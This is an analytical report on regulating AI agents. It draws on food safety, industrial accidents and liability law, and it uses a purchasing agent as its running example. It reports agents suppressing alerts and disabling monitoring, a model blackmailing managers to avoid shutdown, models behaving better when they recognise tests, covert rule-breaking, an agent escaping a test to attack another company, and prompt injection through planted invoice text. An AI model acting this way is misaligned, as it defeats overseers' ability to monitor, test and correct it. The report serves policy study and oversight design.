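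- Safeguard: nobody can design a precise safeguard against an unknown action, so the choice of safeguards is largely informed guesswork.
- Monitor: a reviewer who sees that the purchasing agent changed a supplier's bank details may not be able to tell why, and an agent may learn to get around monitoring that stands between it and its goal.
- Correct: the agent's own explanation of a mistake is unreliable, and one failure reveals little about whether the agent will repeat it.

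A company can still complete all the paperwork, and a regulator can confirm that a test took place and that somebody filled in the risk register, but both can mistake this for safety. Reed and colleagues see the AI Act as especially prone to this problem, because its detailed list of processes encourages officials to check whether each was done. The list's usefulness depends on how well legislators predicted what would go wrong.

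Closer monitoring can also count against the company that does it, because the records document its failures. A company that keeps few records can plausibly say that it did not know about a problem. One finding can be evidence under several laws. If a bank finds through monitoring that its agent treats some applicants unfairly, it may have to answer to its financial regulator, the data protection authority and the AI Act's supervisors.

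Suppose, for example, that the furniture maker's agent leaks a supplier's details ten times a year, the regulator discovers one leak in ten, and the fine for each discovered leak is €50,000. The firm can expect to pay €50,000 a year. Thorough monitoring would prevent six of the leaks but leave a record of the other four, all of which the regulator would then find. The firm's expected fines would quadruple to €200,000 a year even though it had cut the harm by 60%.

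The law can correct this in two ways. It can reduce the fine for leaks that a firm finds and reports itself, in this example to below €12,500. Or it can penalise the lack of monitoring, with an expected penalty of more than €150,000. Britain's data protection regulator already says it takes self-reporting into account, but a reduction of unspecified size may not be enough to change a company's decision. Coglianese and Lazer found the same difficulty with duties to plan.

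Reed and colleagues think governance duties remain appropriate if oversight moves from reviewing documents afterwards to monitoring systems as they run.

### Monitors, auditors, safety cases and insiders

In practice that means giving reviewers live access to an agent's logs and test results, and possibly the authority to suspend it. No human team could read everything a busy agent does, so software would have to do much of the monitoring. The Mills Review at the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, recommends that the regulator develop AI agents for supervision, partly because a fault in a widely used model could affect many firms at once without being obvious at any one of them.

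Monitoring answers the complaint that reviews come too late, but the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company can reduce this risk by running its monitoring on a separate system with separate credentials. Even then, the monitor can only flag behaviour that it classifies as suspicious.

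Outside audits address a different weakness, that companies assess their own work. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify" for California, including legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. The Code of Practice gives independent evaluators a role before release, whereas SB 53 requires only disclosure. The Peanut Corporation audit is a reason to care about who hires the evaluator. An evaluator also needs enough access and time to look for problems the company did not list. Otherwise, the audit only confirms that the company followed its own plan.

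A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a plan, which describes what the company will do, it has to explain why those measures should be sufficient, so a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

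For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that no more than €10,000 a month can go to the wrong account. The argument would run roughly as follows:

1. The bank pays only accounts on a register. Evidence: the bank's settings, and a failed test payment to an unlisted account.
2. The agent cannot change the register. Evidence: its credentials, and the results of people trying to make it do so.
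3. If an account on the register is wrong anyway, a monthly cap of €10,000 limits the loss. Evidence: a test payment that would have exceeded the cap, which the bank refused.

A reviewer can see that the second step depends entirely on how staff add new suppliers. If the agent emails the accounts department to say that a supplier has changed banks, and someone updates the register without checking, the thief can still receive up to €10,000 a month.

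This argument relies on controls around the agent. In a 2024 paper on how developers could write safety cases for advanced AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues also describe three other arguments: that the system is incapable of causing the harm, that it is capable but can be trusted, and that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Incapability is the easiest to defend, but developers can rely on it less as models improve. Trustworthiness is much harder to show, since a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

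Safety cases can also be written for show. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, a year after its safety case was completed. An official inquiry found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. A safety case is only useful if its reader is competent and is allowed to reject it. No American AI law gives a regulator the power to do so before release. The Code of Practice comes closer, because a company must justify its decision that the risk is acceptable, but the AI Act doesn't require the regulator's approval either.

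Whistleblowers can reveal what all these documents leave out. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU law also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a tool for such reports, along with a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. If California's figures are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about dozens of incidents that the public did not know about. But insiders can report only what they have noticed, and Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Coglianese and Crum suggest a central reporting system modelled on the one in aviation, which would also let outsiders report what an agent did to them.

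### A hazard analysis for an agent that picks its own steps

The juice maker begins its hazard analysis with a flow chart, but the furniture maker can't draw one for its purchasing agent. If the agent chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, most of which differ in ways that don't matter.

The firm can work backwards instead. It lists the losses that it or others could suffer, asks what the agent would need to reach in order to cause each one, and puts the control there. Engineers already analyse complex systems this way. One such method, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of broken parts. For the purchasing agent, the result might begin like this:

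| Loss | Some possible causes | Control | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to a thief | Planted text, a misread account number, a false message from another agent | The bank pays only registered accounts, up to a cap | Changes to the register |
| A supplier's bank details leak | The agent quotes them in an email to a rival supplier | Keep the details where the agent cannot read them | Account numbers in outgoing email |
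| The warehouse fills with unwanted boxes | An invented stock figure | A monthly limit on orders | Orders compared with sales |
| The agent fixes prices with other buyers' agents | Each agent learns to follow the others' bids | None that is reliable | Bids that move together for weeks |

The second column gives only examples of causes, which is enough because the bank's controls apply whatever the reason for a bad payment. The last row has no good control. If the firm knows this before launch, it could let the agent collect quotes but have a person negotiate.

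The remaining HACCP steps carry over with some changes. The payment cap serves as the critical limit. Correction is harder than in a juice factory. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic shutdown needs a trigger defined in advance, and that undoing an agent's work needs a safe earlier state to return to. Once a payment has left the bank, there is no such state, so the firm should put its strictest controls before actions it cannot reverse.

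Verification means attacking the agent with fake invoices and misleading emails, and repeating the attacks whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. Chemical plants must review equipment changes before making them, but a furniture maker may not know that its supplier has changed the agent's model. The test results may no longer hold after such a change, though most of the list of losses will still apply.

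Working backwards from a loss still fails if nobody thinks of that loss. In 2025 few people would have listed "the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find its lowest price" as a hazard of buying cardboard boxes. After the Hugging Face attack, that hazard belongs in the analysis of any agent that can run its own code on the internet. A company can control it by removing that ability, which a purchasing agent hardly needs. The furniture maker would probably not connect the attack to its own purchasing agent. A regulator that collects incident reports from many companies could send it a list of new hazards, then ask what it had done about each one.

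## Standards for measured results, from Salmonella limits to AI safety tests

A regulator that asks a company how it has addressed each hazard still has to judge the answer. A performance standard, such as the juice rule's 100,000-fold cut in bacteria, reduces that work because the regulator only has to check a measured result. Such a standard can prevent harm only if someone can measure the result before the harm occurs. Bacteria levels on raw meat meet this condition because a laboratory can test for them before anyone eats the meat. An AI agent's score on a safety test seems to meet it too.

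The measured result also has to be connected to the harm. Wray (2008), in *Performance-Based Regulations*, requires a credible link between what a government rule does and the outcome it is meant to produce. That link has been a problem in American meat regulation for 30 years.

### Supreme Beef and the meat it bought

In 1996 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the USDA agency that inspects meat, limited the share of a plant's raw meat samples that could contain *Salmonella*. For ground beef the limit was 7.5%, based on how common the bacterium was nationally. If a plant failed three series of tests in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, without whom the plant could not legally sell its meat.

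Supreme Beef Processors, a meat grinder in Texas, had *Salmonella* in 47% of its samples in the first series of tests and 20.8% in the second. The company's own tests on parallel samples in the second series gave 7.5%, exactly the limit. When the third series was also heading for failure, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors and the company sued. It argued that it had failed because it bought beef trimmings that already contained more *Salmonella* than other cuts. The USDA did not dispute this but replied that a grinder has to match its controls to the meat it buys.

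A federal appeals court ruled for the company in December 2001. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. versus United States Department of Agriculture*, Higginbotham (2001) explains for the court that the law covered meat made harmful by insanitary conditions inside a plant. FSIS tested only the finished meat, so it had no baseline for telling how much *Salmonella* the plant had added. The court therefore concluded that the standard regulated the meat the company bought, which the law did not allow. It also mattered that *Salmonella* did not by itself make raw beef illegal to sell, because ordinary cooking kills it.

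The ruling did not stop agencies from requiring plants to treat contamination that comes from outside. The court distinguished an earlier case in which the FDA had made processors heat smoked fish to prevent botulism. The spores arrived with the fish, but the heating took place in the plant.

Suppose one grinder buys meat with 5% of samples contaminated and sells meat with 7%, while another buys at 40% and sells at 20%. The first passes although it made the meat worse, and the second fails although it halved the contamination. But a shopper is better off with meat from the first grinder. A test of the finished product therefore protects shoppers reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how well a plant controls contamination.

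### Faults that arrive with the model

The furniture maker is in much the same position as the second grinder, because the model it gets from the developer may already tend to obey planted text. Suppose the model follows planted payment instructions in 4% of test attacks, and the furniture maker's controls cut successful thefts to 0.2%. A competitor that adds no controls, but uses a model that follows the instructions in only 0.1% of attacks, gets a better result with less effort.

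A regulator could test the model alone and then test the complete agent with the deployer's controls. The difference between the two results measures what the deployer contributed, so a standard for the deployer's diligence should use that difference. A standard meant to protect suppliers has to use the second result, because it measures how safe the money is.

The court decided *Supreme Beef* on the wording of an old statute, so a legislature could write an AI law that covers inherited faults. There is a decent case for such a law, because a deployer could demand test results from its model's developer, much as the USDA had suggested that grinders could put limits on bacteria into their purchasing contracts. But this works only if the deployer can compare models and bargain with developers, and a small furniture maker can do little of either.

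### Cleaner chicken and as many illnesses

After the ruling, FSIS stopped withdrawing inspectors over failed *Salmonella* tests. A failure now leads to an in-depth review of the plant's HACCP plan and sanitation (FSIS, *Changes to the Salmonella Verification Testing Program*, 2019), so the outcome standard now triggers a check of the plant's process.

The ground beef standard fell out of use after FSIS began testing 325 grams of meat per sample in 2014, instead of 25. A larger portion is more likely to contain *Salmonella*, so FSIS could no longer compare the results with a limit based on the smaller one. It proposed a replacement standard in 2019, but *Food Safety* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, listed that work as paused.

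The poultry standards stayed in use, and FSIS publishes how each plant performs against them. Contamination fell, by 75% in chicken parts according to Food Safety Magazine's *FSIS Reports 75 Percent Reduction of Salmonella in Poultry* (2022). But FSIS acknowledges in its *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2024) that the standards have had no observable effect on illness, which has stayed at more than 1.3 million estimated *Salmonella* infections a year for two decades.

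That total includes infections from every source, so increases elsewhere could hide a benefit from cleaner poultry. But the figures for poultry alone do not support this explanation. The Consumer Federation of America (2021), a campaign group, cites FSIS officials who said that infections attributed to poultry had risen by around 40% since 2012. The group blames the measure used in the standard, which counts all of the more than 2,500 types of *Salmonella* equally, although many rarely make anyone ill. A plant can therefore meet the standard by getting rid of those mostly harmless types.

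In 2024 FSIS proposed a measure closer to the harm. It would have barred plants from selling raw chicken or ground turkey that had at least 10 *Salmonella* bacteria per gram (or per millilitre of rinse water) and contained any of the most dangerous types. Slaughter plants would also have had to take paired samples near the start and at the end of the line, which would have given them the kind of baseline missing in *Supreme Beef*. *FSIS Poultry Exploratory Sampling Program Report* (Boynton, Haro and colleagues, 2024) found that when FSIS tried paired sampling itself, the share of carcasses with *Salmonella* fell by 92% between the two points.

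The agency withdrew the proposal in April 2025. It had received more than 7,000 comments, and CIDRAP News' *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* reports that they objected to the agency's legal authority, the science and the cost. Industry and consumer groups still disagreed by the time of a public meeting in January 2026. Henderson (2026), in *USDA-FSIS Describes Vision for Science-Based Approach to Reducing Salmonella in Poultry*, reports that industry groups defended the withdrawal because *Salmonella* occurs naturally, while consumer groups asked for the proposal back.

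One numerical limit does exist in law. Since 2024, raw breaded stuffed chicken has counted as adulterated if it contains at least one *Salmonella* bacterium per gram. FSIS has never enforced this limit, and in December 2025 it postponed testing indefinitely. According to FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025), a legal sample with 0.9 bacteria per gram has a 75% chance of testing at or above the limit, and one with 0.5 has a 40% chance. The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing* reports that Consumer Reports has asked for the data behind this decision because FSIS had earlier said that accurate tests were available. FSIS could still have used the imperfect test by acting only on readings far above the limit, which would have missed some illegal chicken but caught the most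 contaminated.

FSIS is running a voluntary pilot that it announced in June 2026. A participating plant either measures *Salmonella* at many points along its line, which the industry calls biomapping, or adds a control step that it has shown to work (FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026)). FSIS may then judge the plant on as little as 13 weeks of results instead of 52. The food safety lawyer Bill Marler complains in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the agency is collecting more data without deciding what is illegal. His description is fair, but biomapping can show where in the plant contamination increases, which a test of the finished product cannot.

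### Low injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire.

Falling injury rates had reassured BP. Such rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, as the CSB's chair pointed out in Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP's reliance on them had "created a false sense of confidence". OSHA also concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. It made only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998, despite the site's history of fatal accidents.

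*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) looked beyond a single refinery to see whether injury rates are a poor guide in general. It compared injury records with accident reports from 1,086 American plants for 1996 to 2000. It counted an accident as major if it killed someone, forced people to evacuate or shelter, harmed the environment or caused at least $100,000 of damage.

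Plants that had a major accident reported an average of 2.62 work injuries and illnesses a year per 100 workers, compared with 3.46 at the other plants. These raw averages differ mostly because of the kinds of plant involved. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants have few injuries but relatively large chemical hazards.

Elliott and colleagues corrected for this by scoring the hazard at each plant. For every listed chemical, they divided the largest stock by the EPA's threshold and took the logarithm to base 2, then added up the results. A plant with 10,000 pounds of chlorine, four times the threshold of 2,500, scores 2. Among plants with similar scores, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and accidents. Plants with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical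 accident that hurt someone, but this could easily have been due to chance.

Only 53 of the plants in the comparison had a major accident, so the study could have missed a moderate link between injury rates and major accidents. Still, it does not support the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of disaster.

Since Texas City, the industry has developed separate indicators for process safety, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. These count events such as leaks of flammable material, which can have the same causes as an explosion. For the purchasing agent, ordering the wrong size of box is comparable to a slip on the stairs, and it is a worse indicator of theft than how often the bank has to refuse a payment to an unregistered account.

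### How much a clean test record proves

If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

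| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But an agent that fails once in 10,000 actions has a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, and it would fail about 100 times in a million actions.

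The standard suggested earlier for purchasing agents, at most one misdirected payment in 100,000, would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to confirm, or about 474,000 with one failure. At perhaps 200 payments a month, the furniture maker would need 125 years of perfect results. A payment company that handled ten million agent payments a month would have enough data within a day, so a limit this strict makes sense only for somebody who can pool results from many deployers.

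The law also has to say who must prove what. Suppose the agent passes all 1,000 tests it is given. If the company has to prove that the agent meets a limit of one failure in 100,000, this evidence is far too weak, because the true failure rate could still be 300 times higher. If the regulator has to prove a breach, it can't, because the agent never failed. But even one failure in those 1,000 tests would be fairly strong evidence of a breach, since an agent that met the limit would have only a 1% chance of failing at all. A test this small is therefore useful mainly for catching agents that fail far more often than the limit allows.

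All of this assumes independent trials that resemble real use. A company might produce 1,000 tests by rewording 50 scenarios. If the agent treats every version of a scenario alike, there are only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 6%. Thieves also keep trying until they find wording that works and then use it on everyone, so their attacks aren't random.

### Models that recognise a test

The AI laws described earlier require companies to test their largest models but mostly let them choose the pass mark. Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators require standardised tests before release, comparable to crash tests for cars. The tests would check whether an agent stays controllable and within its permitted level of agency when someone tries to push it beyond that level.

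Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A car cannot change its behaviour in this way for a crash test. Language models, however, seem to learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the actual test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for random guessing. Models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests of chatbots, which is a problem for regulating agents by their test results.

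AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulated company, where Claude threatened managers to avoid a shutdown, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the belief may not explain the whole gap.

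In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers added such remarks to its written reasoning, and more common when they removed them. Some of the drop may therefore have come from the model getting better at spotting tests.

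Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Suppressing the internal activity linked to that suspicion made the model misbehave more in some cases. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo, an outside evaluator, saw so much awareness of testing in its preliminary work that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

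Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 55% of real situations but in only 6.5% of the tests it recognises as tests, and it recognises nine tests in ten. The measured rate will settle at about 11%, however many tests the regulator runs. The 3/n bound fails for the same reason, because it applies only to situations that the model treats like the tests.

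### Realistic tests and incident rates

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. A tester could take a week of the furniture maker's real supplier emails, change one invoice and run the agent on a copy of the company's systems. The regulator could also require evidence that the tests are realistic. To get it, testers could ask the model to tell the tests from real work, as Needham and colleagues did. If the model does little better than guessing, the test results deserve more trust.

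Tests can only be so realistic, though. Staging a convincing attack on a power grid requires either a very elaborate copy or a real grid, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test whose boundaries failed.

The agency score that Boddy and Joseph propose could help here, because a model that behaves well only for the test may be less able to disguise its internal activity than its answers. The score builds on work in which researchers read and adjusted a chatbot's internal estimate of a user's age, gender and education. Those traits are much narrower than an agent's persistence in pursuing a goal. Still, the Anthropic experiment with suppressed suspicion suggests that looking inside a model can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

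Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving the cars on the road with portable measuring equipment, and the EU later added a road test to its approval procedure to address the problem. The equivalent for agents is to monitor them in use and make the incident rate the measured result, for example misdirected payments per million.

This gives up part of the advantage of a performance standard, because some harm has happened by the time anyone counts it. Counting near misses helps, because they can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Suppose a payment company normally blocks 15 attempted payments to unregistered accounts per million payments, and after a model update it blocks 45. Over two million payments, that is 90 blocked attempts instead of the expected 30, far more than chance would explain. The company could return to the old model before any money is lost. It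 should count these attempts separately from everyday errors, since a fall in wrongly sized boxes could otherwise hide a rise in attempted thefts.

An incident rate also depends on monitoring, because a company that detects fewer failures will report a lower rate. Like the German banks, the company gains from a low number. The regulator can test the monitoring by planting failures of its own. If it puts 200 harmless fake thefts into a company's payment records and the company finds 150, the detection rate is 75%, and 30 reported incidents probably mean about 40 real ones. This estimate is too low if real thefts are harder to spot than the fake ones, so the regulator would have to update its fakes as thieves change their methods.

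## Harm thresholds and liability after damage is done

An incident rate measures harm that has already happened. The law can also make the company pay for that harm, which gives it a reason to prevent further harm without an official telling it how. Economists usually compare liability with safety regulation using the criteria in Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

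### Who knows, who pays and who gets sued

Shavell's comparison depends on four considerations:

1. Knowledge: a company usually knows better than an official what its activity is worth, how dangerous it is and what a precaution would cost. Liability lets the company act on that knowledge.
2. Ability to pay: a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about harm beyond that amount.
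3. Escaping suit: victims may not sue if the harm is thinly spread, appears years later or is hard to trace.
4. Running costs: courts cost money only when somebody sues, while inspectors cost money every year, even if nothing goes wrong.

Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while the other two factors favour regulation. Shavell thinks existing law follows this logic fairly well, with courts handling most everyday accidents and regulators handling dangers such as pollution.

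For the furniture maker's purchasing agent, the third consideration favours liability for the missing €40,000, because the unpaid supplier will certainly ask for it, and regulation for a data leak, because the supplier may never trace it. The knowledge argument is also weaker than usual for agents, because a company that lets an agent choose its own steps may not know the risk much better than the regulator does.

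### A firm with too little to lose

Suppose a developer's experiments have a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a $5 million precaution that removes the risk is worth taking. But if the developer has only $100 million in assets, its own expected loss is only $1 million, and it saves $4 million on average by skipping the precaution.

In general, a firm with assets A, facing a probability p of causing harm H, will buy a precaution that costs c only if

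p × min(H, A) > c.

In this example, the firm needs assets of more than $500 million before liability changes its decision.

The chance that a firm won't be sued makes this worse. If victims win compensation in only 40% of cases, even a firm that could pay the full $1 billion expects to lose $4 million and skips the $5 million precaution. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by 2.5. But only firms with assets above $1.25 billion would then have enough at stake to buy the precaution, so the multiplier does little about firms that can't pay.

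The largest AI developers could pay $1 billion in damages, but not the full cost of an engineered pandemic. Many companies that deploy agents are too small to pay even $1 billion.

### Insurance, minimum assets and near misses

Compulsory insurance is the most common reply. If the law required $1 billion of cover, an insurer that charged exactly the expected cost would charge $10 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so the developer would spend the $5 million on the precaution. The insurer would need to be able to check that the precaution was in place, but unlike the auditor that Peanut Corporation hired, it would have its own money at stake.

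Insurers may not be able to offer that much cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private lawsuit against five AI companies, cites a warning in Anthropic's share filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list risks broadly in such filings to protect themselves from shareholders, so the warning is not an estimate. But insurers have little loss history, and one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

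American nuclear law offers a partial solution. It requires reactor operators to buy $500 million of private insurance per site and to pay into a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. The law caps operators' liability at about that level, so the public carries the risk of anything worse. The shared pool also gives each operator a reason to care how carefully the others work, which could be useful among AI developers.

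A minimum-assets rule would bar the $100 million developer from running the experiment until it had $500 million in assets. The rule is simple, but it excludes careful small firms, and a large company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that holds only the minimum. California and New York, by contrast, impose their heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a poorer developer, which has less to fear from a lawsuit, also has lighter duties. Few such developers can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which limits the problem for now.

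The third reply is to charge companies for near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have become a disaster too large to pay for. In the example, the developer cannot pay for $900 million of the possible harm. If there are 20 near misses for every catastrophe, a charge of $45 million for each near miss covers that amount, and a firm with $100 million can pay it. But the charge depends on the court's estimate of that ratio. If the court thinks there are 200 near misses for every catastrophe, the charge falls to $4.5 million. The precaution must also prevent near misses, or the charge will not encourage anyone to buy it.

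### Liability on top of a minimum standard

Regulation has a different weakness, because regulators cannot see how risky each firm is. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that society generally gains from using both. The invented figures below, in thousands of euros a year, show how that can happen with two firms that run purchasing agents.

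| Precaution | Cost to the firm | Harm at the low-risk firm | Harm at the high-risk firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 500 |
| Basic control | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Full control | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each firm expects to pay for only 35% of the harm it does, because many victims never find out who was responsible. Adding the cost of precautions to the remaining harm gives these totals:

| Legal rule | Low-risk firm chooses | High-risk firm chooses | Total cost |
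|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | None | Full | 70 |
| Basic control required, no liability | Basic | Basic | 125 |
| Full control required, no liability | Full | Full | 80 |
| Basic control required, with liability | Basic | Full | 55 |

Under liability alone, the low-risk firm does nothing, because the basic control costs €10,000 and saves it only €8,750 in damages. Under regulation alone, the regulator would have to require full control from every firm. If liability also applies, the regulator can require less, because the high-risk firm would face enough in damages to do the rest voluntarily.

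### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The AI laws in California and New York use large-scale harm to define what developers must prepare for. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

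| Rule | Harm | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | The developer's safety framework must address the risk |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Includes any death or bodily injury from a loss of control or a stolen model, and any catastrophe as defined above | A report to the state |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | A ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm |
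| EU Code of Practice | Includes one death, or a serious cybersecurity breach | A report within 10 days for a death, or 5 days for a breach |

New York's later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's definition. Neither state's law requires a developer to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, who have to sue under ordinary liability law.

The words "single incident" could matter a good deal for agents. Reaching $1 billion would take 25,000 thefts of $40,000 each. If one planted line of text caused that many thefts through copies of a purchasing agent in an afternoon, a court would have to decide whether they were one incident or 25,000.

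One objection to catastrophe thresholds is that they give regulators nothing to learn from until it is too late. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of no catastrophe in five years is about 60%. By then the developers will have replaced their models many times. The objection is weaker against the duty to plan, which applies before any harm occurs, but it is strong against a reporting duty or penalty that starts only at 50 deaths.

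### Reporting the smaller failures

Incident reporting is the best answer to this objection, if the law covers the right incidents. SB 53 covers some incidents short of catastrophe, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many of the losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators could therefore fall outside the definition.

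New York's original bill was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request, the escape of a model's files and critical failures of its controls, whenever the event was evidence of an increased risk of disaster. That approach suits agents better because reporting should depend on whether an event shares causes with a catastrophe, as small leaks do with refinery explosions. An agent leaving its test environment or using a password nobody gave it should be a reportable event even if it does no damage.

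Such a rule could produce many reports. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, the number of suspected loss-of-control events that AI companies were investigating after the Hugging Face attack rose from dozens to hundreds and then thousands. A small office could not read thousands of narrative reports, so it would need a standard form and a quick way to identify new kinds of failure.

Companies also need a reason to report honestly. In American aviation, pilots send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. But the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI uses the losses of control that the company admitted to investigators. That admission was not a routine report, but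 other companies' lawyers will have noticed that it was used against OpenAI. A legislature could bar the state from using a company's prompt report against it in a penalty case, but still let the state prove the same facts in other ways.

### Blaming the agent

Data protection authorities have consistently rejected the argument that a company should not be liable because its agent acted on its own. The Dutch tax authority made this argument when its scoring system discriminated against benefit applicants. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority had also recovered debts from those applicants in a way that did serious long-term damage. The regulator replied that an organisation becomes responsible when it deploys such a system and uses its output, and a parliamentary report in December 2020 supported that position.

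French, British, Italian and Greek authorities took the same view of Clearview AI, whose software collected more than three billion images of faces from the internet. EU data protection law binds whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and that includes anyone who chooses to let an agent make those decisions.

British regulators take a similar position on agents. On 30 October 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which consists of the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, published a joint statement on personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It explains how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use them. The forum had already said in March that existing law covers agents and that organisations remain responsible for compliance,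 according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. The competition regulator's guidance is blunter, and the lawyers Davey and Derkacz read it as a message that autonomy and technical complexity will not count as mitigating factors.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) repeats the March paper's example of a shop's AI assistant that could concern all four regulators at once. Their powers do not fully overlap, however. When X's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the communications regulator, Ofcom, could examine how the platform X had dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal images, but it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created them. In February 2026 the data protection regulator, the ICO, opened its own investigations into X and the developer xAI to establish whether they had processed personal data lawfully and built in adequate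 safeguards. Those questions cover how the images were made as well as how they spread.

Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, which may allow them to reuse part of the barred argument. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. Reed and colleagues cite the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained.

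Liability depends heavily on how precisely the company had to foresee what happened. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, so it usually doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted every step by which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. Since July 2026, it has been hard to argue that an agent's escape from a cybersecurity test was unforeseeable.

### How strict duties soften

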